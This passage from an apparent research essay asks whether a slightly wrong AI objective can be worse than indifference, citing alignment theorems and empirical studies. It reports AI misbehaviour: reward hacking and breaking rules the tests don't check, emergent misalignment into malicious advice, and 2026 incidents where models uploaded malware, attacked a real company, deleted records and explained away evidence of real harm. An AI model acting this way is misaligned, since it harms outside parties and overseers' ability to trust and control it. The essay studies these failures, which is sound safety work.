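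When values add together, the value of the outcome equals the cosine of the angle between the intended weights and the weights the AI uses. A small angle loses almost no value, and a slightly wrong objective is worse than indifference only when the angle is more than 90 degrees. With ten equally weighted values, that requires reversing at least six of them.

Reversing just one of the ten values makes the outcome negative if that value, perhaps freedom from agony, has more than three times the weight of each of the others. At four times the weight, the result is −0.28. So someone who gives suffering special weight can accept that values add together and still expect a single reversal to be worse than paperclips.

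More power doesn't change the ranking of the outcomes. If the budget is 100 instead of 1, every amount is ten times as large. An AI that omits one of the ten things produces a world worth 9.5 if values add, and an AI that reverses one produces a world worth −10 if only the weakest counts. The indifferent AI's world is still worth zero.

The squares in the budget limit the harm from weighting errors. If the AI could trade one thing for another at a fixed rate, it would spend the whole budget on the thing with the highest weight, as happened with joy when the weights were 0.51 and 0.49. This would do no harm if values add, because every division of the budget would be equally good, but the total value would drop to zero if only the weakest value counts.

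### When the AI gains by making something worse

In this model, the AI ignores an omitted value and leaves it at zero. In the real world, it may gain by making that value worse. For example, a factory owner who cares only about output dumps waste in the nearby river because that is cheaper than treating it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. The AI's objective includes only some of them.

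"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if an AI's objective omits some of the attributes people value, and the AI's changes to the world eventually settle down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that minimum, the AI could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

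Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't go below zero, it produces about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or wellbeing, for a total of 14.1.

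Whether that is a disaster depends on the floor. Neth uses an example with two values, happiness x and beauty y, in which the value of the world is x + y and resources limit the AI to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best world has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6.64. An AI that cares only about happiness pushes beauty down to its floor. If the floor is 0, happiness reaches 4.25, which is also the world's total value. If the floor is −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, and the total falls to about −5.7. The AI gives up ten more units of beauty for 0.07 more units of happiness because it would trade any amount of beauty for any gain in happiness.

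Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave an exact condition under which an incomplete objective can do unlimited harm. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Even then, the theorem guarantees great harm only if the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough, and Neth objects that it may not be. The condition also excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, although a proxy objective can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem covers only objectives that leave something out, not those that use the wrong weights or measure something correlated with what people want.

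Neth proposes a simpler condition. An AI that maximizes the incomplete objective will eventually make the world worse than it is now if today's world has more than the minimum of some good that the objective omits, and every possible world with only the minimum of that good would be worse than today's. In the example with a floor of zero, an AI that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty lowers the total from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, it raises the total from 4 to 4.25, which is still 2.4 short of the best possible total.

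A world worse than today's isn't necessarily worse than the one an indifferent AI would produce. Neither paper compares an incomplete objective with indifference, but the theorem about floors implies a ranking. An AI that optimizes only for paperclips omits everything people value, so it pushes every attribute to its floor. An AI that omits one attribute pushes only that one to its floor. People always prefer more of each attribute in this model, so omitting one can't be worse than omitting all of them. If happiness and beauty both have a floor of −10, the AI that omits beauty produces a world worth −5.7, and the paperclip AI produces one worth −20.

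This is a strong argument against the dip for omission errors, but it works only if more of every attribute is always better. That isn't true of the number of minds, because more minds make the world worse if their lives are bad. Suppose an AI's objective includes the number of minds but omits how well their lives go, and good lives take more resources than bad ones. The AI then makes as many minds as it can, using as few resources as possible for each, and the result may be worse than the paperclip AI's world, which has no minds.

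Leaving something out of an AI's objective can therefore produce the dip when the value of something still in the objective depends on what was left out. MisconfiguredMinds is an example, though the same omission produces the cliff if the minds that take the fewest resources feel nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out more generally that an incomplete objective isn't necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the AI.

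### Everything included, wrongly traded off

An objective can include everything people value and still set the wrong trade-offs between those things. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs that, like people, want more of every valued thing, but may trade one for another at different rates than people would.

Such an AI ends up at a world on the frontier, where nobody can have more of one valued thing without having less of another. But by the theorem, for every point on the frontier, some objective of this kind leads the AI there. So if people would hate even one of those worlds, an AI that cares about all the right things could still choose it.

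Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many bad meals. One possible objective always gives some credit for satisfaction, but is still highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is as low as possible.

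The theorem allows any trade-off rates, so it doesn't show that slightly wrong rates would have this result. In the model with ten values, an AI that gives one of them ten times its proper weight still produces a world worth 0.58 if values add and 0.30 if only the weakest counts. Both are far from ideal but better than indifference. Cross and colleagues also found that an AI of this kind could choose the worst possible world only if the set of possible worlds has a shape they call "not terribly natural".

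Experiments suggest that harm from a wrong objective can appear suddenly as an AI becomes more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty objectives in four simulated environments, including one where the AI controls traffic. Some of the objectives used the wrong weights, some measured the right concept in the wrong way, and some measured it over too small an area. In some cases, more capable models did abruptly worse by the intended standard while pursuing the same faulty objective. So a weak AI's good results may not show how much harm the same objective would do in a strong one.

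### A spike that tests would miss

If an AI's objective never misjudges an option's value by more than ε, the option it scores highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one it considered, however hard it optimizes. That guarantee fails if the objective can be badly wrong in even a tiny share of situations.

Cross and colleagues consider developers who require an AI's values to be close to human values almost always. The developers choose a tolerance α for the size of a disagreement and a limit β on how often the AI may exceed it. If α and β are both 0.01, the AI's score for a randomly chosen world must be within 0.01 of the human score more than 99 percent of the time. By the theorem, whatever tolerance and limit the developers choose, some objective passes the test and still leads a strong enough optimizer to the worst possible world.

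The proof constructs a slightly wrong objective from the human value function, which scores every world from 0 to 1. It adds a thin spike that rises to 1 at a world people score at 0, and slightly lowers the highest scores so that no other world reaches 1. The new objective agrees closely with human values except inside the spike and a matching pit that the proof needs for technical reasons. Both can be as narrow as the limit requires. A weak optimizer may never find the spike, but a strong one will find the world at its tip.

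A spike doesn't have to be very thin to escape notice if worlds can differ in many ways. Suppose ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each world, and the spike extends 0.1 from its centre in every direction. It then fills about one four-billionth of the space, so a test on a million random worlds would almost certainly miss it. A realistic description of the world would need far more than ten numbers.

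Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic objectives exist but do not show that training is likely to produce them, and they describe the one in their proof as "not particularly natural". They expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each objective. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and an objective with a spike on the worst possible world looks unnecessarily complicated. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody knows which language fits training.

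### How often a random error wins

Cross and colleagues illustrate a simpler version of their theorem with a railway junction. An AI controls two switches, each of which sends a train straight or makes it turn. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | A catastrophic objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
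| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI's objective scores three of the four settings correctly, but the AI still chooses the crash. This can happen because people score the best setting at 0.9, so a mistaken score can be higher. If people consider no setting perfect, one wrong score is enough for disaster. If some settings are perfect, disaster is certain only when the AI's scores are wrong for all of them and at least one other setting. With 10,000 perfect settings among a million, that takes 10,001 errors.

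The table shows the worst error someone could choose. A further calculation, which isn't in the paper, estimates what happens when the error is random. One of the four settings is picked at random, and its score is replaced with a random number between 0 and 1. The AI then chooses the setting with the highest score.

If the error changes the score of the best setting, the AI still chooses that setting when the new score is above 0.7, which happens 30 percent of the time. Otherwise it chooses the setting worth 0.7. The expected human value is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76. If the error changes the score of any other setting, the AI chooses that setting only when its new score is above 0.9, which happens 10 percent of the time. The expected human values in those three cases are 0.88, 0.85 and 0.81. The average over all four cases is 0.825.

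In the railway example, a completely random objective represents indifference. It is equally likely to favour any of the four settings, so its expected value is 0.5 and it causes a crash 25 percent of the time. The objective with one random error causes a crash 2.5 percent of the time. A small random error is much better than indifference here, although a deliberately chosen error could be much worse.

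The advantage disappears in a larger world. Suppose there are a million settings, with a quarter of them at each of the four human values, and some of them receive random scores.

| Wrong scores in a million | Chance that the AI chooses a wrongly scored setting | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.86 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.69 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.54 |
| 44 | 99% | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.50 |

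An objective that is right about 99 percent of settings does as badly as a random one, and so does an objective that is right about 99.99 percent. The outcome depends on the number of errors, not on the share of settings they affect. When there are many errors, at least one wrongly scored setting will almost certainly score above 0.9, and a strong optimizer will find it. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, and it produces the cliff.

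Strong optimization of this slightly wrong objective can produce a result as bad as indifference, but not worse on average. The errors are unrelated to how good or bad a setting is, so the highest-scoring setting is effectively random. The result would be worse than indifference only if the errors favoured bad settings. If they affected only the settings that end in a crash, for example, the expected human value would drop to almost zero.

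The calculation depends on people scoring the best setting below the maximum of 1. If they scored it at 0.9999 instead of 0.9, 10,000 errors would have only a 63 percent chance of producing a higher score, and if they scored it at 1, no error could exceed it. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A trained system usually scores similar situations similarly, so a million settings may give it far fewer than a million separate chances to be wrong. But its errors then come in clusters, so it can give a high score to a whole class of bad outcomes.

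### How much an AI would have to know

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar result by counting information. They study objectives that judge only outcomes, and ask how much an objective must contain about what people want before a very capable AI can safely maximize it. Their theorem has the form

bits of information needed ≥ D / p

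Here p is the highest chance that an AI with full knowledge of its environment could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D grows with the gap between a safe result and the result of maximizing an unrelated objective. The AI may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective must identify many alternatives, and the smaller p is, the more it must identify.

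For example, suppose a safe result is worth 0.5 and an unrelated objective would produce a result worth about 0.001. D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers could easily supply that much data. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a good contingency plan might include millions or billions of outcomes.

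An AI that manages the software for a power grid might be rewarded for avoiding outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI could loosen the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and alter the simulator so that its software still passes, which could lead to a catastrophic blackout. The designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

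The theorem assumes that knowing how much people value one outcome reveals nothing about how much they value another. This resembles the House-of-Cards landscape in biology, where every genotype has its own random fitness. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes and giving every outcome in a group the same value, but the values of different groups are still unrelated. Human values are more regular. Someone who knows that torture is bad in one city can infer that it is bad in the next. If an AI can learn such regularities, it may need much less information than the theorem requires.

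In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) propose a scale for judging the results. It starts at the outcome if nobody deploys the AI and runs toward the outcome if the world follows a simple course unrelated to human preferences, so that the benefits of past human activity disappear. They measure a catastrophe by how far the AI's outcome falls from the first toward the second. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but the outcome falls only a tiny distance along the scale.

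They argue that an AI with a wrong objective should do less harm than an equally capable AI that deliberately opposes human preferences. Clearing a rainforest is catastrophic for its animals, but setting out to torture them would be worse. This fits the cliff, but the argument is about what misaligned AI would typically be like, and their earlier work contains a counterexample.

### Means mistaken for ends

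*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI with a nearly correct objective that does as much harm as a malicious AI. The objective is slightly wrong because it counts something people do to reach a goal as part of the goal.

In an everyday version, a day of ordinary life is worth 0 to a traveller, a day waiting at the airport is worth −1, and a day on holiday is worth 1,000. Even when the traveller tries to leave, it takes about 1,000 days of ordinary life before a trip becomes possible. A full cycle, including one day at the airport and one on holiday, lasts about 1,002 days and is worth 999, or nearly 1 a day.

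An AI that watches the traveller's choices might conclude that they like airports, because they always go to the airport when they can. Suppose it gives a day at the airport a value of 50, one-twentieth of a holiday, and gets everything else right. The normal cycle of life, airport and holiday is then worth about 1.05 a day under its objective, while staying at the airport is worth 50 a day. So the AI keeps the traveller at the airport forever, at a true value of −1 a day, which is as bad as any policy could do in this small world, even one designed to make the traveller miserable.

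Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. The airport matters a great deal as the way to a holiday, so even a small share of that importance, wrongly counted as enjoyment, outweighs the real discomfort. They also proved that a common method of learning objectives from human choices can cause the confusion, because it doesn't account for people choosing with the future in mind.

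The error is dangerous because the environment has a very good state that people can't visit often, and an unpleasant state on the way to it where an AI can keep them. Exams and medical treatment share some of these features. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and a more general version remains to be proved. The theorem also assumes that the AI mixes up means and ends in a particular mathematical way, which is unlikely to hold exactly in practice.

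This is still better support for the dip than a spike on the worst possible world. It requires only a common method of learning and people who put up with unpleasant things for good reasons, not a flipped sign or an improbable coincidence. An indifferent AI would have no reason to keep anyone at the airport. But the dip appears only if the AI keeps people alive and able to suffer, and it wouldn't need to if empty airports satisfied its mistaken preference.

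### When small errors stay small

Several results describe conditions under which an AI with a wrong objective still does good. The simplest condition is that the AI can't change anything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if the omitted attributes stay fixed, and the objective values the others correctly given those fixed levels, every improvement by the AI's standard is also an improvement for people. Fixing the omitted attributes would prevent an AI from trading beauty for happiness, but designers would need a way to protect things they may have forgotten.

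They also showed that an incomplete objective can be safe for small changes if it includes the attributes that currently matter most to people, relative to the resources they require. An AI that wastes nothing then improves the world as long as it stays close to the starting point, and the improvements can continue if people keep updating the objective as conditions change. Neth points out that this requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure in the first place. Neth suggests stopping the AI whenever life seems to be getting worse, but the harm may appear late or have other causes, and the AI has to let people switch it off.

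Marklund and colleagues have a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Designers can construct an objective that does some good if the AI optimizes it only weakly, however little information about human preferences they can supply. The law requires only that, among the best ways of acting without that information, some sometimes turn out better than others. Weak optimization then favours the better ones, but too much optimization leads the AI to outcomes where the objective is wrong.

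The protection in these results comes from limiting the AI's power or keeping its objective open to correction. The results don't apply to a slightly misaligned AI that can no longer be corrected and optimizes as hard as it can. For that AI, the outcome depends on whether its objective is nearly right everywhere, including in worlds nobody has seen.

The size of the worst possible harm also matters. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AI programs that design their successors, while people decide which programs get more computing power. Under certain conditions, almost all the programs end up close to the best achievable score. Suppose the average usefulness to people of programs with a given score is bounded and changes smoothly with that score. Overall usefulness then settles at the level expected for the best score, because the few low-scoring programs that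 remain have too little effect to change it.

That conclusion fails if there is no limit to the harm one program can do. A single bad program can then outweigh all the good ones, just as one terrible near miss can outweigh 999 good ones.

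## Whether errors in real AI systems distort, omit or reverse

The theorems about optimization cover every possible error in an objective, whether or not training would produce it. The worst near misses require a reversal, because an AI is unlikely to fill the universe with torment unless something in its objective favours torment. Real AI systems are much weaker than the AIs in these arguments, but they go wrong often enough to give some evidence about which kinds of error training produces.

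### A training run with its sign flipped

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then practised writing text that the second model rated highly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. In simplified form, GPT-2's training score was

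score = r − β × drift

Here r is the predicted rating, drift measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of the original GPT-2, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The penalty keeps the text fluent.

Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The likeliest reading is that the first reversal applied to the whole score, which would have rewarded drift, and that the second turned the drift term back into a penalty:

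score = −r − β × drift

Under the intended score, the best possible model writes each text with a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), where ρ is the original GPT-2's probability of writing it. Under the flipped score, the exponent becomes −r/β. Suppose β is 1 and the original GPT-2 was equally likely to write a cheerful sentence rated +2 and an obscene one rated −2. Correct training makes the cheerful sentence about 55 times as likely as the obscene one, and flipped training reverses that ratio. If a string of nonsense has the same rating as the obscene sentence but was a billion times less likely before training, it is still a billion times less likely afterward.

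The instructions had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested that labelers should be able to stop a bad run, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

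This is a small, real version of SignFlip. The rule against explicit text did the damage because it specified exactly what people didn't want, and the flipped model was rewarded for producing it. The intact penalty also contributed, much as a dominant-negative protein does harm because it can still bind to its partners. But the output was "maximally bad" only by ratings of short passages, and nobody was hurt.

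The same project also produced a more ordinary error. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Copied text is easy to check for accuracy, so labelers who worked quickly came to prefer it. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time for news and 71 percent for Reddit. The labelers usually preferred its summaries to human-written ones, though the researchers did not.

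The training signal gave too much weight to one sign of quality. This distortion did little harm. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 29 of the trained model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each before training. Training on the slightly wrong objective was therefore much better than no training, while training on the reversed one was worse than no training.

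### Would anyone notice?

The GPT-2 bug prompted a forum debate in 2020 about whether something similar could happen to a far more powerful AI. The person who raised the question had thought that outcomes worse than death would take an extremely unlikely accident, but was no longer so sure.

One participant estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before its developers noticed. In this participant's experience, training with the wrong sign usually produces a system that learns nothing useful. Another also estimated about one in a million, reasoning that the bug had already happened once at a major AI company and that extra caution might reduce the odds only about tenfold, but thought even that was probably far too high a risk of something so bad. The questioner lowered their own estimate from roughly 1 in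 3,000 to 1 in 30,000 and still found it alarming.

Others worried more about errors after deployment. A programmer might change the meaning of a database setting and forget to update a program that relies on it. An AI that is still learning could then start to pursue the opposite of its target. Developers test for such mistakes, but tests sometimes fail, and major accidents often happen when several safeguards fail together.

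A reversed AI might also hide the problem. The main answer in the debate was that deception takes skill, so an AI whose sign is wrong from the start would reveal the error before it learned to deceive anyone. This is reassuring about an AI that starts with no knowledge, but developers now usually train a language model on vast amounts of text before applying rewards, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A sign error in the later stage would affect a model that already knows a great deal, which is why GPT-2's output was coherent. The argument that a reversed system would fail to learn is therefore weaker for modern AI than for the systems that participant had in mind.

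### From bad car advice to robbing banks

Training data can also move a model toward the opposite of what its makers want, even when the code contains no sign error.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to coding after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

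In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested how general it is. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and answer each question correctly, obviously wrongly and subtly wrongly. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions, most of which had nothing to do with its training. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

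Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment in the model trained on it, and none of the correct sets did. When a model trained only on bad car maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because the obvious ones tended to make the model absurd instead of malicious.

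Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. This too produced broad misalignment in many cases, even though a single score conveys far less information than a written example. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

The effect also appears in smaller models. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining coherent 99 percent of the time. The two groups used different graders, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

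In these experiments, researchers deliberately chose data that rewarded bad behaviour, so the results are good evidence that a small push in the wrong direction can have broad effects, but weak evidence about how often accidental errors push that way. Some of Wang and colleagues' other tests are more like accidental errors.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice or insecure code | Broad misalignment |
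| Correct advice or secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Rewards for cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Ordinary text written by people | Broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned already |
| Training to answer every request, without safety examples | Misalignment in a few narrow areas |

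The last row describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI built for internal tests, leaving examples of refusals out of its training and rewarding it for answering everything. The model sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't raised the subject. Nobody had trained it to do that, and Wang and colleagues think the behaviour probably generalised from its training to be unconditionally helpful. Leaving something out of training therefore had an effect that looks more like a reversal than an omission, at least for a few kinds of question.

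Accidental errors would usually affect only part of a dataset. When training data mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared with 25 percent of the health advice wrong, but only with 75 percent of the code bad. Few developers would overlook errors on that scale in a field they could check. They might overlook them if the AI's answers were beyond its graders' expertise, or if it learned to cheat in ways nobody could detect.

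### How near is the villain?

If a small change can turn a model's intended character into its opposite, reversal errors could be common even if nobody gets a minus sign wrong. Wang and colleagues looked for such a nearby opposite inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active in the misaligned models, strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

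The most powerful of the ten, called the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active when the model processes the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the misaligned reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, during its first round of training on text. Fine-tuning it on bad advice then makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, and it takes on their other habits too. The design distance to a villain is small because the model has already learned to imitate one.

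*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this account and reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and changing features in the other direction brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. A search of a million web pages for text linked to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

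These models behave badly in uneven ways, though, whereas a true opposite, an AI with a flipped sign, would be wrong about everything people value. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, and reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

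A fictional villain also has ordinary human goals, such as money and power, along with a cartoonish cruelty. That cruelty might still worry someone who fears SignFlip, since an indifferent AI lacks it. But imitating a villain in conversation is very different from searching for the worst future that human values can describe. The evidence supports a nearby state in which only some values are reversed.

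This misalignment was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours didn't fully return to normal.

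### Random changes to the weights

Emergent misalignment comes from training that pushes a model toward bad behaviour. Random changes to a model's weights aren't aimed at any behaviour, so they more closely resemble the mutations in Fisher's model.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, made random changes of increasing size to four open models and counted how often each changed model refused 80 harmful requests. Small changes had almost no effect on refusals. Beyond a certain size, the models suddenly stopped refusing, although they could still write fluently. They call the safe region around each original model a "safety basin". Unlike Fisher's hill, which slopes smoothly down from its peak, this landscape is flat near the original model and then drops sharply.

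The models beyond the edge seem to have lost their reluctance to help with harmful requests, which is an omission. But the test can't rule out a reversal, which would be worse. A model that obeys everyone and a model that wants to hurt people would both comply with harmful requests and get the same score. Telling them apart would require asking harmless questions, as the studies of emergent misalignment did.

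Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and larger basins in larger models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they calculated with 99 percent confidence that small changes in more than 90 percent of random directions leave its safety score unchanged.

They also searched for the most damaging direction, and even a tiny step that way destroyed all the abilities they measured. Because they were searching for a broken model, not a malicious one, this result doesn't rule out a short path to malice. Fine-tuning fell between the two extremes. Training on data similar to the original did little damage, but ten steps of training on harmful answers destroyed one model's safety and left its mathematics and coding abilities intact. This makes it more dangerous than a model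 that has lost its abilities as well.

### Why harmless training can do damage

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why fine-tuning is riskier than random change. It starts from evidence that a model's safety depends heavily on a small number of the billions of directions its weights could move in. In an earlier experiment it cites, removing a particular 3 percent of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3 percent had almost no effect.

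On average, a random step in a space of n dimensions has a fraction d/n of its squared length in any d given directions. If a model has a billion weights and 100 directions matter for safety, that fraction is one ten-millionth. Random changes to the weights should therefore be nearly harmless unless they are very large, which fits the flat bottom of the safety basin.

Fine-tuning follows a path instead of taking a random step. Each update changes the model, and so changes the direction of the next update. Even if the path starts at right angles to every sensitive direction, it can curve toward them. If this curving has strength γ, the distance moved in the sensitive directions after a short training time t is roughly

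γt²/2

The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, and tripling it multiplies it by 81. The damage grows smoothly but can look sudden because almost all of it comes late.

The theory applies only to early training and assumes that the original model is already ideal. The main experiments tested other parts of it. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how far each dataset moved the models in the sensitive directions. This measure mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones when they updated all the weights, but it worked less well with LoRA, a very common method that uses less compute and adds a small set of new weights.

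In this theory, damage means that a model becomes less likely to respond as its makers wanted. The equations don't distinguish between a model that responds uselessly, one that obeys harmful requests and one that becomes hostile. The theory helps explain why errors can spread from harmless training, but not how often those errors are reversals.

### Inconsistent mistakes

A reversed objective does the most harm when an AI pursues it consistently. An AI that helps and hurts people unpredictably is dangerous, but it isn't steadily working toward misery. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how consistent real errors are by giving a model the same question, usually at least 30 times, and calculating how much of its error is consistent (bias) and how much varies between attempts (variance). The experiments used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks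 and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimizer moving toward the bottom of a bowl-shaped objective, much like the one in the comparison with Fisher's model. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

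These results suggest that many failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They are weak evidence about near misses in particular, because each task had a clear correct answer and the researchers saw no meaningful error in the training objective. Averaging many answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged, so methods that make AI more reliable would make a reversed objective more dangerous.

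### The break-ins of 2026

More recent models can pursue a single task for many hours. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The seven runs involved each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

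In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed attacking it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records.

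Anthropic found two recurring faults. The models recklessly kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. They also showed bias by explaining away evidence that the systems were real. The assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done.

Each of the three kinds of error should make a model respond differently to evidence that real people will be harmed. A model whose concern for outsiders is reversed would attack more often, one with no concern would attack just as often, and one with too little concern would attack less often. Anthropic ran something close to this test by restarting the models partway through and editing what they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the evidence became clearer, but stopped when the evidence became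 unmistakable.

This points to a weighting error, made worse by faulty beliefs. The models gave too much weight to finishing the task and too little to the people it might hurt. The test isn't conclusive, because a model might stop to follow its developers' rules rather than out of concern for victims. But nothing suggests that the models valued the harm itself. An AI that cared only about finding the secret text would have had no reason to stop, so on this evidence the slightly misaligned models were somewhat better than an indifferent one would have been.

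Anthropic then built a simulation of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. That description was correct, so the rates are hard to apply to the real world.

The cause is still uncertain, but Anthropic suspects that reward hacking (earning rewards by cheating instead of doing the task) explains much of the difference between models. In a related simulation, none of eight standard models attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, but a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked it in 38 percent of runs.

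Anthropic also sorted the milder cases of biased reasoning from Mythos 5's training. In the largest group, 42 percent of the cases, the model broke a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. Most of the rest were excuses for giving up, guesses at the answer key, loopholes and dismissed failures. All of these are ways to get a reward with less work. The search was for biased reasoning and wouldn't have counted every other kind of error, but the results suggest that training often produces shortcuts.

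### Which errors survive

People could still correct the systems in all of these cases. OpenAI's researchers found the GPT-2 bug, a small amount of good data repaired GPT-4o, and Anthropic's newer models behaved better in its simulations. The question about near misses concerns errors that nobody catches until it is too late to correct them, and the mix of distortions, omissions and reversals among those errors may differ from the mix that training produces.

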